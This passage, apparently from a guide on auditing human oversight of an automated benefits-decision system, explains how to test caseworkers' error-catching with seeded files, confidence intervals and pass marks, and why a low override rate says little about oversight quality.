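| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% | 4 hours |
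| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 8 hours |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% | 20 hours |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% | 80 hours |

Twenty hours per caseworker is a lot for an office already short of reviewers. The office could instead give ten caseworkers 20 files each, with five errors in each set, for a total of 50 errors and two hours of work per person. It would then learn how well the team performs, but almost nothing about any one member. Because some caseworkers are better than others, the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the formula gives.

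The 150 correct files matter as well. Suppose she wrongly changes three of them, or 2%. Suppose also that the real system gets 5% of proposals wrong and that she always enters the right amount when she catches an error. She then lowers the error rate as long as she wrongly changes fewer than about 4.2% of correct proposals. Her 2% is below that limit, but the confidence interval for three out of 150 runs from 0.7% to 5.7%, so the office has good reason to think she helps but no proof.

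No law or agreed standard establishes that 80% is enough to pass. To be fairly sure that its caseworker catches at least 70% of errors, an office could require the bottom of the interval to be above 70%, in which case she would have needed 42 out of 50. The right pass mark depends on the consequences of the errors she misses. If a team handles 400 proposals a day, 5% of them wrong, and catches 80% of the errors, it lets four through daily. The office might accept that if the errors are allowances that are €5 too low, but it should add a second reader if they are refusals.

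The office should also look at which ten errors she missed. If they are unrelated, that suggests tiredness or haste. If eight of them involved student grants, she needs an afternoon of training on those, and a colleague can take the student grant files until then. The office should set the pass mark before the test, because once it knows that its most experienced caseworker scored 74%, it will be tempted to decide that 70% is enough.

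### Why a low override rate proves little

Many offices will already have one figure without running any test, the share of proposals that their staff override. It is tempting to read a low rate as a sign that people are rubber-stamping, or that the system is excellent. Either could be true. Take two offices that each handle 10,000 proposals and override 100 of them:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
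| Wrong proposals from the system | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong proposals that staff corrected | 90 | 90 |
| Correct proposals that staff wrongly changed | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors left after oversight | 20 | 920 |

Staff in Office A caught 90% of the system's errors, and staff in Office B caught 9%. The override rate doesn't show this difference because it depends on both how often the system is wrong and how well people check. A high rate could come from a poor system or from caseworkers who distrust a good one.

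To find out which office it resembles, a deployer has to look at the proposals its staff accepted. An experienced colleague could draw 200 of them at random and work out each amount without seeing the system's proposal or the first caseworker's decision. She would find about 18 errors in Office B and most likely none in Office A. At fifteen minutes a file, the check takes 50 hours, which an office could spread over a year. An inspector would learn much more from the result than from the override rate.
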